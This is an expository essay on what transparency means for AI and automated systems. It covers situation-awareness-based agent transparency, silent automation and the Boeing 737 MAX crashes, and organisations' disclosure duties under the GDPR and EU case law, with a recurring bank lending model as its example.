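SAT starts from situation awareness, which is a person's perception of what is happening, understanding of it, and projection of what comes next. Mica Endsley published the theory in 1995, and *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) illustrates it with a fighter pilot who notices three enemy aircraft, infers their probable intent from their positions, and then estimates how likely they are to attack. Each stage builds on the one before. An operator working with an agent has to be aware of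 the agent as well as the surroundings, and SAT lists the information needed for this.

Chen and colleagues describe the three levels in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency and Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2018). At Level 1, the agent's display shows its current state, goals, intentions and plans. At Level 2, it shows the agent's reasoning and the constraints on its planning. At Level 3, it shows the outcomes the agent predicts, the likelihood of success or failure and the uncertainty in those predictions.

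One of their projects involved a simulated robotic mule that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. The simplest display showed where the mule was, what resources it had left, where it was heading and what it had detected around it. A second version added the main "motivator" behind its actions, such as saving time. A third added the mule's expected resource use and arrival time, and a fourth used shading to show how uncertain the information was.

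Level 2 matters most when the operator has better information than the agent. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a planning agent reports that it considered three constraints. The operator knows from intelligence reports that one of them is unimportant and tells the agent to ignore it. If the agent had presented only its plan, the operator might not have realised that a better one was possible.

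SAT uses Endsley's division into perception, comprehension and projection, but does not require each stage to build on the last. Chen and colleagues call their levels independent and, as Bhaskara notes, do not consider all three necessary every time. An operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action (Level 1) and its likely result (Level 3), without the reasoning (Level 2).

Level 1 draws heavily on the belief-desire-intention framework, which computer scientists use to describe rational agents. Beliefs are an agent's information about the world, desires are the goals it could pursue, and intentions are the goals it has committed to. The agent updates its beliefs, selects a goal and carries out a plan. SAT uses the framework as a list of what an operator should know about. On the mule's display, for instance, the objects the mule had detected were beliefs and its destination was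 an intention.

In the 2014 version, as Bhaskara sets it out, Lee and See's three categories of purpose, process and performance all appear in Level 1, rather than one at each level. There, process means the agent's planning and progress, and performance means how it is currently doing. The agent's performance history appears in both Level 2 and Level 3.

### Whether SAT's levels are consistent

Skraaning and colleagues criticise SAT for weak conceptual foundations, ambiguous content and structure, and overreach. Their most specific objection is that designers have applied it inconsistently. They found that some interfaces displayed information at a different level from the one their designers had specified, or at several levels at once, and that interfaces from the laboratory that developed SAT were inconsistent with one another.

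The published descriptions show both problems. The simplest display for the robotic mule was supposed to contain only Level 1 information, but it showed the strongest influence on the mule's reasoning. The next display added the top motivator behind the mule's actions and plans as Level 2 information. It is hard to see why only the motivator counts as reasoning.

Bhaskara's review shows how much the displays varied. It covers five studies, three of which used SAT to define their levels of transparency. All five began with basic information, such as a recommended route, and then added the agent's reasoning. They diverged at the next step:

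- In some studies the agent predicted the consequences of its plan, such as which vehicle would arrive first.
- In another it reported uncertainty, for example about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.
- In another it gave the time of the report behind its advice, such as a report of dense fog from an hour earlier. The experimenters did not mean this to convey uncertainty, but it seems to have confused people.

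If operators do better or worse with "high transparency" in these studies, a designer cannot tell which kind of information was responsible. This problem also affects any attempt to combine the results, which are mixed.

Chen and colleagues hold that the information an operator needs depends on the task, so a mule's display should differ from that of an agent planning a search. This would justify different content at the same level, but it does not explain why the same kind of information appears at different levels.

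The revised model that Chen and colleagues published in 2018 comes closest to answering the report by Skraaning and colleagues, although it came out before that report. In this Dynamic SAT model, goals, reasoning and projections influence one another continuously. For example, if a vehicle meets an obstruction, its projected outcome changes, and it may then have to adopt another plan. An agent's record of past errors belongs with its projections but also affects how it reasons about its limits, which is a reason for past performance to appear in more than one place. The revision also has people share their own goals and reasoning with the agent, and it includes who is responsible for what, as Lyons's teamwork model does.

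The revision makes the overlap easier to understand, but gives designers no rule for assigning information to a level. It also makes the levels harder to use as a scale. If reasoning and projections depend on each other, a display with all three levels contains more information than one with two, but nobody can say how much more, or whether another designer's three-level display contains the same information. SAT is more convincing as a checklist of what an operator may need than as a measure of a system's transparency.

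### Defining the three disclosures

The models have enough in common to support three definitions. The definitions classify information by subject, so a designer can apply them without deciding which level of a display the information belongs to.

Goals are what a system is meant to achieve. Disclosing them means stating what the system's output refers to, what purpose the system serves and the conditions in which its designers meant it to be used. If the system acts over time, it also means stating what its current actions are meant to achieve. This covers what Lee and See call purpose, Lyons's intentional model and part of his task model, and the goals and plans in SAT's Level 1.

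A system's inner workings are how it turns inputs into outputs. They include the information it uses, the rules or weights it applies, the constraints it follows and its intermediate results. Lee and See's process, Lyons's analytical model and SAT's Level 2 are mostly about inner workings.

Performance is how well a system does its intended task and when it fails. Disclosing it requires evidence of how the system's outputs compared with what happened, preferably broken down by situation. It corresponds to what Lee and See also call performance, to the capabilities and errors in Lyons's task model, and to the reliability and likelihood of error in SAT's Level 3.

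SAT places an agent's estimate of its own chance of success at Level 3, alongside the agent's history of errors. But the agent's inner workings produce this estimate, and it can be as wrong as any other output. It becomes information about performance only when someone has compared earlier estimates with results.

If a bank discloses only the inner workings of the lending model, the officer can see the formula, all its weights and the limit of 0.35, but not what counts as a default. The name "probability of default" suggests the chance that a borrower will never repay. But the bank may have trained the formula on records that mark a loan as defaulted as soon as a payment is 90 days late. A borrower who falls three months behind, then catches up and repays the loan in full with interest, would then count as a default.

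Nor does the formula predict how much money the bank will lose. Imagine that one applicant wants £2,000 and has a probability of default of 0.40, while another wants £20,000 and has a probability of 0.15. If the bank recovers half of what defaulting borrowers owe, and both would default owing the full amount, the expected losses before interest are:

small loan: 0.40 × £2,000 × 0.5 = £400

large loan: 0.15 × £20,000 × 0.5 = £1,500

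The bank's rule refuses the small loan and grants the large one, which may be sensible if the aim is to avoid arrears. But an officer who thinks the score measures expected loss will misread both cases. Studying the model's weights would not prevent this mistake, but one sentence stating the model's goal would.

The system's performance is hidden too. Suppose the bank runs the formula on loans it made before it had the model, and finds 1,000 borrowers with scores near 0.50. About 500 should have defaulted, but only 300 did. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since it would usually move the total by only 15 or 20. The real risk for applicants like the one in the example seems to be about 0.30. That is below the bank's limit, so the bank is refusing people its own policy would accept. Changing the formula's starting value from −2.0 to about −2.85 would correct the error for these applicants,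 because it would lower their z to about −0.85, which gives a probability of 0.30.

This evidence is also limited because loan officers chose the old borrowers, and may have picked people who seemed reliable for reasons that the application form did not record. Other applicants with the same score might default more often. Once the bank refuses everyone above 0.35, it can no longer learn whether they would have defaulted. A full disclosure of performance would therefore state where the 1,000 cases came from, as well as how many defaulted.

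Disclosing performance alone would also not be enough, because a loan officer who knew only that 30% of similar borrowers had defaulted could not tell that a mistaken entry had raised this applicant's score. The operator needs to know the system's goal to interpret the score, its inner workings to check the individual case, and its past performance to decide how much to rely on the score.

### What XAI methods disclose

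Most XAI methods disclose a system's inner workings. Skraaning and colleagues say that both models interpretable by design and post hoc explanations do this. The table applies the three definitions to common XAI methods, and to documents and tests that organisations often produce separately.

| What the bank could provide | What the loan officer would learn | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The formula, a small decision tree or a rule list | How the model turns any applicant's details into a result | Inner workings |
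| Importance scores for the inputs | Which details affect the model's output most, in general or for one applicant | Inner workings |
| A counterfactual explanation | A change in the applicant's details that would reverse the decision | Inner workings |
| Similar past cases | Which earlier applicants resemble this one and, if the bank includes the outcomes, how a few of them turned out | Inner workings, with a little performance |
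| A log of the system's steps | What information it retrieved and what it did with it | Inner workings |
| A model card, a standard document describing a model | What the model is for, what data trained it and where it works badly | Goals and performance |
| A test on past loans | How often borrowers with each score defaulted | Performance |
| The model's own confidence estimate | How likely the model's output is to be right, according to the model | Performance, if someone has checked earlier estimates |

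For post hoc methods, the entries describe what the officer would learn if the explanation were faithful.

The division is not absolute, because XAI researchers aim to do more than explain how models work. In a survey of earlier research, Naik and colleagues list three aims for XAI: to improve people's understanding of a model, to help them recognise its uncertainty and to support calibrated trust. Mueller and colleagues say that decision makers need to understand how a system works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it. But an officer cannot learn from an importance score how often the model is mistaken, and a bank could use every explanation technique in the table without telling its officers about the 300 defaults.

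Confidence estimates are easy to mistake for a record of performance because they look like one. The lending model's 0.50, printed beside every application, is an estimate of what will happen to the borrower, and it was 20 percentage points too high for the 1,000 old loans. Language models raise the same issue. One builder interviewed by Naik and colleagues had shown users a model's estimate of its confidence in each reply, and his team had considered letting people hide replies below a percentage they chose. This would help users only if replies with higher estimates were right more often. Another interviewee expected users to tell the makers of such a system to "prove it".

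### What counts as the goal of a system that learns

Disclosing a system's goal is straightforward if its designers wrote the goal into its software. The robotic mule's software ranked competing motivators, so its display could show the one currently ranked highest. The lending formula contains no such explicit goal. "Goal" could mean the training objective, an instruction given to the system, or an aim observers infer from its behaviour.

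A training objective is the quantity that a system is trained to maximize or minimize. For the lending formula, training adjusted the weights so that the predicted probabilities fitted the records of payments 90 days late as closely as possible. The bank has the broader purpose of lending profitably and within the law. Disclosing the goal properly means telling the officer both the training objective and the bank's purpose, because the difference between them leads people to misuse the score.

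Stating a goal does not justify it. Mueller and colleagues cite the computer scientist Ed Felten, who points out that people can understand how an algorithm works and still want an explanation of how it is consistent with a legal or moral code. A loan officer may know exactly what the bank's model predicts and still think that a single late payment is a poor reason to refuse someone a loan. But the officer could not object to the model's aim if the bank had never disclosed it.

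The training objective is much less informative for agents built on large language models. Developers train such a model to predict text, then adjust it with further training, and users give it tasks in ordinary language. The same model may check bank statements in the morning and write code in the afternoon, so an operator can't learn from the training objective what the agent is doing.

The instruction is a better guide, but it records only what somebody asked for. Two of the people Naik and colleagues interviewed wanted information that it would not give them. One wanted to see exactly what an agent "is actually working on" and what it knew each time it made a decision, because errors could enter there. Another wanted a log of what information the agents had fetched, which tools they had picked and how they had interacted, with the reasons for each choice.

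The gap can widen when several agents work together. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a group of language-model agents and tells a coordinating agent to assess applications fairly under its lending policy. The coordinator tells a second agent to find evidence of missed payments, and a third agent drafts a decision from what the second returns. Each agent has followed its instructions, but the second has looked only for reasons to refuse. An officer who reads the bank's original instruction will think the system is weighing both sides. To find the problem, the officer would have to see the coordinator's instruction to the second agent.

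Sometimes even a complete set of instructions doesn't show what a system is aiming for, and people have to infer its aim from what it does. If the second agent always stops reading at the first missed payment, an observer might conclude that it aims to refuse applicants quickly. But it might also have a limit on how many pages it can read, or it might treat one missed payment as a complete answer to its instruction. The bank could test these possibilities by moving the missed payment to a different page, or by asking the agent for evidence of regular payments instead. Until then, the inferred aim is a hypothesis, and a screen that presented it as the agent's goal would be misleading. The bank could also ask the agent for its aim, but the answer may not be faithful.

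This is a problem for SAT, whose Level 1 treats goals and intentions as facts that a display can report. That works for agents whose software represents goals explicitly, as in the belief-desire-intention framework. Lee and See avoid the problem by defining purpose in terms of the designers' intentions, which exist whatever a learned system does. But those intentions cannot tell an operator whether a particular agent has deviated from them, which is what Lyons's operator needed to know about the hovering robot.

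The interviews are limited evidence about operators because the interviewees were all builders with at least intermediate knowledge of generative AI. One thought ordinary users would gain more from a summary of a system's purpose, strengths and weaknesses than from technical detail. Another doubted that customers would ask for transparency before they were convinced that the system worked.

For an agent of this kind, an operator's display could at least separate the different things "goal" can refer to. It could show the instruction the agent received and who or what wrote it, list the actions the agent has taken, and label any statement of the agent's aim as an inference, with the evidence for it. A loan officer who saw "instructed by the coordinating agent to find missed payments" next to a draft refusal would know to ask whether the system had also checked for payments made on time.

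## Transparency as automation that the user does not notice

Seeing-through transparency is based on some engineers' preference that people never have to think about the system at all. Skraaning and colleagues found this preference in teleoperation (the remote control of machines), computer networks and mobile communications. Thinking about the system interrupts the task, as when a loan officer stops thinking about the applicant to read a log of an agent's actions.

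If a robot arm is transparent in this sense, someone using it to close a valve on the seabed can think about the valve without having to think about the motors in the arm. Similarly, if a machine storing a file on a computer network fails and another takes over, the changeover is transparent when the person reading the file doesn't notice it. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, quote Turilli and Floridi's observation that in computer science the word is more likely to refer to "information invisibility". XAI grew out of computer science, but its researchers gave the word nearly the opposite meaning.

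### The skilled user and the hammer

Philosophers had described the same experience with much simpler tools. Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, takes his main example from Martin Heidegger. A skilled carpenter whose hammering is going well is aware of the work but does not consciously notice the hammer, the nails or the bench as separate objects. Wheeler also uses Maurice Merleau-Ponty's example of a blind person with a cane. A practised user locates objects through the cane without noticing it, much as a sighted person sees without noticing their eyes.

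This kind of transparency disappears when something goes wrong. A driver may adjust to a slightly weak clutch almost without thinking, but a recurring engine fault needs a mechanic who knows how engines work. Wheeler calls this change intrusion, and the more a device intrudes, the more its user has to think about it.

Andrada and colleagues call this transparency-in-use, and emphasise that it depends on the user's skill as well as the device. The user has to be able to operate the device fluently and interpret its information easily. The bank's software might be transparent in this sense to an experienced loan officer, who glances at the score and turns straight to the applicant, but not to a new colleague who is still learning where everything is on the screen.

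Andrada and colleagues contrast this kind of transparency with reflective transparency, which people have when they can see into a system and think about how it works or what it does. Beyond the operator's display, they include information about algorithms and data, material facts such as energy use and working conditions in manufacturing, and the system's effects on its users. For example, someone who relies on satellite navigation for years may become worse at finding their own way.

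A device can be transparent in either sense without the other. An engineer may understand exactly how a machine works but still have to concentrate on operating it, while an expert may use a device without noticing it or knowing what happens inside it. Andrada and colleagues give the example of Facebook's algorithm for selecting posts, which users hardly notice and can learn little about.

A neural network is not transparent in the engineers' sense merely because nobody can explain it. Skraaning and colleagues accept the resemblance, but point out that the network's opacity usually results from its complexity or immaturity. Designers can deliberately aim for seeing-through transparency, and may fully understand the mechanism they are hiding.

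### The case for silent automation

The main argument for hiding automation is that attention is limited. A driver who is reading a message about a change of route is not watching the road, and Andrada and colleagues warn that a navigation system with obtrusive alerts would probably be very dangerous. Skraaning and colleagues expect that operators would almost certainly be overloaded with information if designers of advanced automation tried to show them everything. They cite a 2009 simulator experiment as evidence that disclosure can distract people from their main tasks.

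Skraaning and colleagues' best example of automation that works well unnoticed is electronic stability control in cars. When a car starts to lose its grip during braking or steering, the system compensates automatically. They say that it saves thousands of lives worldwide every year, and they see little technical reason to make its workings visible to drivers. An explanation would be useless in a skid, because the driver would have no time to read it and would need to keep steering anyway.

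The lives saved are evidence that stability control works, but not that it works better because it doesn't tell drivers what it is doing. Showing that would require comparing it with a version that does. The system is also not usually hidden completely, since cars normally have a dashboard light that warns of a fault. Drivers can therefore ignore stability control while it is working and still find out when it has stopped.

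### The Boeing 737 MAX

Skraaning and colleagues use two air crashes to show how silent automation can fail. Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, modifying its existing 737 because a new airframe would have been extremely expensive. The more fuel-efficient engines were too large to fit in the old position under the wings, so Boeing mounted them slightly further forward and higher up.

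The new position changed how the aircraft flew, making pilots more likely to raise the nose too steeply and risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining their pilots, so it added software to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. Barshi's *Analyses of the Boeing 737-MAX Accidents* similarly says the software was meant to mimic the older model's pitching behaviour and the feel of its control column.

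The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When pilots were flying manually and a sensor registered too high an angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It can be high even when an aircraft is descending, so Skraaning and colleagues are not quite right to describe the sensor as measuring the climb angle.

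Boeing assumed that MCAS would work reliably in the background and never need the pilots' help. Early design documents included a light to warn pilots if MCAS failed, but not one to show when it was acting. Boeing later combined this light with the failure indicator for the existing speed trim system, and came to treat MCAS as part of that system. Minutes of a meeting record a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". Emails contain requests to remove MCAS from the crew manual and training material, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved.

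PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* quotes the head of Indonesia's accident committee as saying that neither the flight manual nor crew training included information about MCAS. The committee also found that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor.

On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610, and MCAS pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not near a stall. The pilots could counter the movement, but MCAS acted again within seconds because the false readings continued. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta.

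Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa. According to an Ethiopian minister's summary of the findings, quoted in Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report* (2022), the left angle-of-attack sensor failed immediately after take-off, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilot lost control.

Skraaning and colleagues give the number of deaths as 364, but the correct total is 346, so they probably swapped two digits. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* gives 189 deaths for the first crash, and the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019) gives 157 for the second.

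### Opposite instructions for a designer

The two schools would give a designer conflicting advice on how to make MCAS transparent. The table applies the three disclosures from human factors to MCAS.

| What pilots might learn about MCAS | Advice for seeing-into transparency | Advice for seeing-through transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Its goal | Explain in training that it makes the MAX handle like earlier 737s | Make the handling so familiar that pilots need no explanation |
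| Its inner workings | Show when it is moving the stabiliser and which sensor reading triggered it | Show nothing while it is working |
| Its performance | Tell pilots how it can fail and how they would recognise a failure | Make it so reliable that pilots never have to deal with a failure |

The two kinds of transparency conflict most when the same person would receive the same information at the same moment. Andrada and colleagues suggest that one system can often offer both at different times. A navigation system can stay unobtrusive during a drive, then let the driver examine and change how it chooses routes when planning the next journey. They relate the two kinds of transparency to two kinds of human agency. People need transparency-in-use to act fluently, and reflective transparency to reconsider how they use a technology and change it.

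A similar division was possible for MCAS. Pilots could have learned about it in training, seen nothing while it worked normally and received a warning when its sensor became unreliable. Pilots don't read the manual during a stall, so leaving MCAS out of it did not save their attention in the cockpit. The best argument for silent automation therefore supports showing nothing during normal operation, but not hiding the system's existence from its users.

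### How well the label fits the crashes

Skraaning and colleagues say that Boeing deliberately moved from a seeing-into to a seeing-through design. "Seeing-through" is their own term for the design, applied after the crashes. The emails and minutes are good evidence that the company removed information on purpose, but the reason on record is the cost of certification and training. Skraaning and colleagues cite nothing that shows Boeing's designers weighing two ideas of transparency, and they are unsure whether developers know of both. They suggest that the designers may have been worried about giving pilots too many indications, but admit that the accident reports and congressional hearings do not document this well.

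The description fits MCAS well when it was working, because the pilot could fly the MAX as if it were an older 737. It fits the crashes less well, because the pilots noticed that something was forcing the nose down but had no way to identify it. MCAS was then transparent in neither sense. Andrada and colleagues warn that systems of this kind are especially difficult to understand or control when they misbehave.

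A later article by the same research group, *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency*, calls the accidents a "catastrophic failure of automation transparency". A network engineer could take this to mean that the automation had failed to go unnoticed, while a human-factors engineer would understand that the pilots had been unable to see its workings. Because of this ambiguity, Skraaning and colleagues had already proposed calling the human-factors sense "apparency".

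The second crash also makes it doubtful that information alone would have been enough. According to the Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, Boeing issued a bulletin on 6 November 2018 that directed crews to existing procedures for false angle-of-attack readings. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day, four months before the Ethiopian flight. The procedure required pilots to cut electric power to the stabiliser and turn a wheel by hand, but the aircraft was going too fast for the wheel to work. Restoring power allowed MCAS to act again. Skraaning and colleagues make a similar, more general point that people may be able to see what automation is doing without being able to control it.

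Other factors contributed to the crashes. The first contributing factor in the Indonesian report, as listed by the Aviation Safety Network, concerns the assumptions that Boeing and the regulator made about how crews would respond to malfunctions. The full report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), also has sections on the sensor's replacement, the airline's handling of earlier faults and coordination between the pilots. Investigators still disagree about the Ethiopian crash. The NTSB (2023), the US accident investigation agency, objected that the Ethiopian final report paid too little attention to human performance. The crashes are strong evidence that hiding powerful automation can be dangerous, but they cannot show how many lives a better manual or display would have saved.

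### When silence may be acceptable

Skraaning and colleagues call the case a caution, and say explicitly that it does not refute seeing-through design. They speculate that a silent MCAS might have been safe under three conditions:

- MCAS acted only when several angle-of-attack sensors agreed.
- Maintenance of the sensors was less prone to failure.
- The cockpit did not overload pilots or obscure problems.

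Only the first condition concerns the design of MCAS itself, so whether automation can safely run unnoticed also depends on the equipment and people around it. Skraaning and colleagues recommend testing the choice in realistic situations with human operators, and warn against basing it on short-term savings, corporate fashion or operators' preferences alone. They found no existing guidance for choosing between the two designs, so their conditions are a starting point for one kind of aircraft rather than a general rule.

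Checking sensors against one another helps with one type of mistake. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) describes the broader risk that a system cannot tell whether its model of the world matches its actual situation. It may then take actions that suit the model but cause harm in the real world.

The risk is harder to spot when a failure does not interrupt the user. Wheeler notes that interface designers often treat transparency as a mark of good design, on the principle that a doorknob that people notice is probably a bad one. He doubts that this principle suits devices that use deep learning, because deep networks sometimes classify things differently from people. In an experiment he describes, Szegedy and colleagues altered pictures of cars so slightly that people could see no difference, but a network that had recognised the originals classified the altered ones as not showing cars. Wheeler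 then imagines a shopping trolley that uses a network to colour-code food by how healthy it is. A shopper used to the colours might follow a wrong one without noticing.

The bank's software could fail in the same way. Suppose it converts weekly wages into monthly income before it calculates the debt ratio, and does not tell the loan officer. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.2, no missed payments and three years in the job has a z of −1.7 and a probability of default of about 0.15, so the bank should grant the loan. If the software treats the weekly wage as monthly, the debt ratio rises to about 0.87 and the probability of default to about 0.57, and the officer sees what looks like an ordinary refusal.

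Wheeler proposes a middle course, in which a device attracts enough attention for its user to question it without interrupting the task. A road sign does this for a driver. He also describes a gadget that clips onto a shopping trolley and uses lights to show how far food has travelled and whether it is organic. Shoppers said it did not disturb them, although it slowed them down, and they checked more products when it gave a neutral or negative signal. Wheeler takes this delay as evidence that they could still assess the gadget critically. But shoppers who compare more products will not necessarily notice that the gadget is wrong about one of them. Wheeler accepts that his proposal is speculative. Beside the debt ratio, the bank's software could show the note "converted from weekly pay", which the officer could read in a second and check against a payslip.

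## Transparency as information that organisations owe to outsiders

A note on the loan officer's screen does not help the applicant, who sees only the bank's refusal. Applicants did not choose the software and cannot inspect it, but its mistakes affect them. Many people who study AI governance therefore treat transparency as public disclosure, and ask what an organisation must tell outsiders so that they can check and contest a decision.

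On this view, the duty falls on the organisation because the model and its display leave out much of what outsiders need to know. The lending formula does not show who set the limit of 0.35 or whether the bank tried other models. People at the bank made those choices, and only they can answer a complaint, correct a record or withdraw the model. The duty also remains when the technology changes, so a bank that replaces its formula with a neural network still owes the people it refuses an account of its decisions.

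Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, describe how the Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefit. The algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Officials wrongly accused families, some of whom went bankrupt, and thousands of children went into foster care. When families challenged the decisions, officials told them they could not access the algorithm's inputs.

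The case is good evidence that people cannot contest a decision if nobody will show them its basis. It is weaker evidence that publishing the algorithm would have prevented the harm, because strict rules on repaying benefits also caused much of it. The case also shows why informing the operator may not be enough, because the officials who operated the algorithm either did not know how it had reached its results or could not tell the families. Busuioc and colleagues also quote the Netherlands Court of Auditors, which found that ministries with outsourced algorithms knew little about them and referred questions about their quality to the supplier.

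### Disclosure and explanation

Busuioc and colleagues distinguish disclosure from communication. An organisation discloses information when it hands over records, such as source code, training data or meeting minutes, and communicates when it describes those records without releasing them. They argue that XAI has encouraged policymakers to accept communication as transparency, because a company can offer an explanation while keeping its model secret. The company, which has a strong interest in what outsiders learn, then decides what to tell them, and they cannot check whether its account is accurate or complete.

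The problem arises even if every explanation is true. In the lending example, the bank could truthfully tell the applicant that any one of three changes would have secured the loan: no missed payment, a debt ratio of 0.29, or a little over nine years in the job. It could also cite a combination, such as a debt ratio of 0.4 and seven years in the job, which would give a probability of default of about 0.33. Suppose the missed payment was the bank's own mistake. A letter that mentioned only the years in the job would be accurate but would give the applicant no reason to suspect an error. An applicant who received the records would see the missed payment and could dispute it.

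Organisations preferred explanation to disclosure long before they used AI. Busuioc and colleagues describe how the European Central Bank, under pressure to be more open, resisted giving access to raw information and offered to explain its reasoning instead. Raw records have an advantage over such explanations because officials have had fewer chances to adjust them.

One of three recurring objections to disclosure is that source code and training data mean nothing to most people. Busuioc and colleagues accept this, but note that journalists, researchers and regulators can study the material on other people's behalf. They call these groups "fire alarms" because they alert parliaments and courts to problems that an individual could not find. An applicant who could not read code might still benefit if a journalist discovered that the bank's software misread weekly wages.

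Another objection is that people would use published rules to cheat. Busuioc and colleagues quote a warning from Joshua Kroll and colleagues that disclosure might help tax cheats avoid audits. They reply with Rudin's argument that in a well-designed system, attempts to get a better result also serve the system's purpose. For example, a borrower who pays off debts to satisfy the bank becomes a safer borrower. The argument holds only if the inputs are hard to fake, since moving the debts into a relative's name doesn't make the borrower safer. Busuioc and colleagues blame cheating on poorly chosen inputs, such as water use as a sign of benefit fraud.

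The remaining objection is that companies would lose trade secrets. Busuioc and colleagues answer that public authorities could buy models outright, build their own, or refuse to deal with suppliers that insist on secrecy. They also recommend models that are interpretable by design wherever they perform well enough. This would be harder to impose on a private bank, which has its own commercial reasons for keeping its model secret.

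Governments have generally asked for less. *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* is one of the non-binding AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its official rationale says that transparency "carries multiple meanings". The first is telling people when an organisation is using AI. The rationale also covers how developers build, train and operate a system, and the information people need to challenge its output. Under the principle, transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets, which may be too complex to be useful and may contain trade secrets.

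Much of this disagreement is about who receives the information. The OECD's point about complexity is convincing when the recipient is a refused applicant, but not when it is an auditor with the right training. A company could also show a trade secret to a regulator in confidence, which would let an outsider check it without making it public.

Busuioc and colleagues overstate their case when they describe disclosure as involving little or no mediation, because an organisation decides which records to create and how long to keep them. If nobody at the bank wrote down why the limit is 0.35, the bank has no record of the reason to disclose. Their argument is stronger as a claim that disclosure lets outsiders check the bank's account against the evidence, even though the evidence is incomplete.

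### Seeing a system and governing it

Even a complete set of records might change nothing. Ananny and Crawford (2018) object in *Seeing without knowing* that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They ask whether anyone can ever really open a black box, and whether that would be enough. They discuss ten limitations of transparency, including that disclosure may reach people who have no power to act on it, that an organisation can hide important facts in a mass of other material, and that a system may change after people have examined it.

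All three could happen at the bank. It might publish its formula to applicants who have no right of appeal, bury the error in its wage conversion on page 900 of a technical file, or retrain the model a week after an audit.

Busuioc and colleagues reply that transparency is meant to start the process of accountability, not to control a system. In their account, somebody with authority, such as a court or a parliament, must question the organisation after it discloses information. The organisation must then justify itself and may face consequences. If that does not happen, they say, accountability has failed and should be strengthened.

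This defence of the definition works, but most of the practical point still holds, because a legislator who requires disclosure without giving anyone the means to act on it will achieve little. The two papers still differ on how much looking inside a system contributes to accountability. Busuioc and colleagues consider accurate information a necessary condition of accountability, while Ananny and Crawford look for forms of accountability that start from the limits of transparency.

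Outsiders can sometimes hold an organisation to account without seeing inside its system. An auditor could send the bank pairs of applications that differ in one detail and compare the answers. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, the commercial score for predicting rearrest, without access to the model. This outside testing raised a serious question about the score but did not settle it. Researchers have continued to argue about the result, and Busuioc and colleagues quote the conclusion that COMPAS "may still be biased, but we can't tell".

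### The right to an explanation of an automated decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 to organisations that process personal data, gives individuals a right that combines explanation with some disclosure. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and for the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The organisation normally has one month to answer. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked, usually when they collect the data or within a month of obtaining it from another source.

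Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found she was not creditworthy.

Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not told her enough, and the ruling became final. The city authority responsible for enforcing it then decided that the company had already met its obligation, although the company had given her no new information.

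CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. The expert listed the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the company's answer. The Austrian judges asked the Court of Justice how much of this information EU law required the company to disclose.

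The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so an organisation cannot satisfy the duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. It also cannot refuse to explain because the calculation is too complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have altered the result.

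A model can therefore pass Lipton's tests while the organisation using it fails to explain its decisions lawfully. The judges may not have had the lending formula in mind when they mentioned complex formulas, because it is simple compared with most algorithms. But a bank that sent only the formula to an applicant who did not know what e was would risk breaking the law. A bank with a neural network could comply by explaining in plain words which data it used, how it used them and what change would have led to approval, provided that the explanation accurately described what the network did.

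The suggested form of explanation also lets the bank choose which of several true statements to give. Other parts of the GDPR reduce this danger. As the Court points out, the right of access separately covers the personal data themselves. The applicant could therefore request the data along with the explanation and find the mistaken entry.

The case also involved a dispute over trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access when disclosure would compromise a company's business or trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the individual may see.

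This provides the outside check that Busuioc and colleagues found missing from explanations. CK's case shows why it matters, because the Austrian judges saw clear indications that the information she had received was contrary to the facts. But the check is slow and begins only when somebody complains. The Court of Justice gave its judgment more than five years after the Austrian ruling in CK's favour, and the Austrian court still had to apply that judgment.

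### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on providers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, as the bank does. Three articles contain the main transparency duties.

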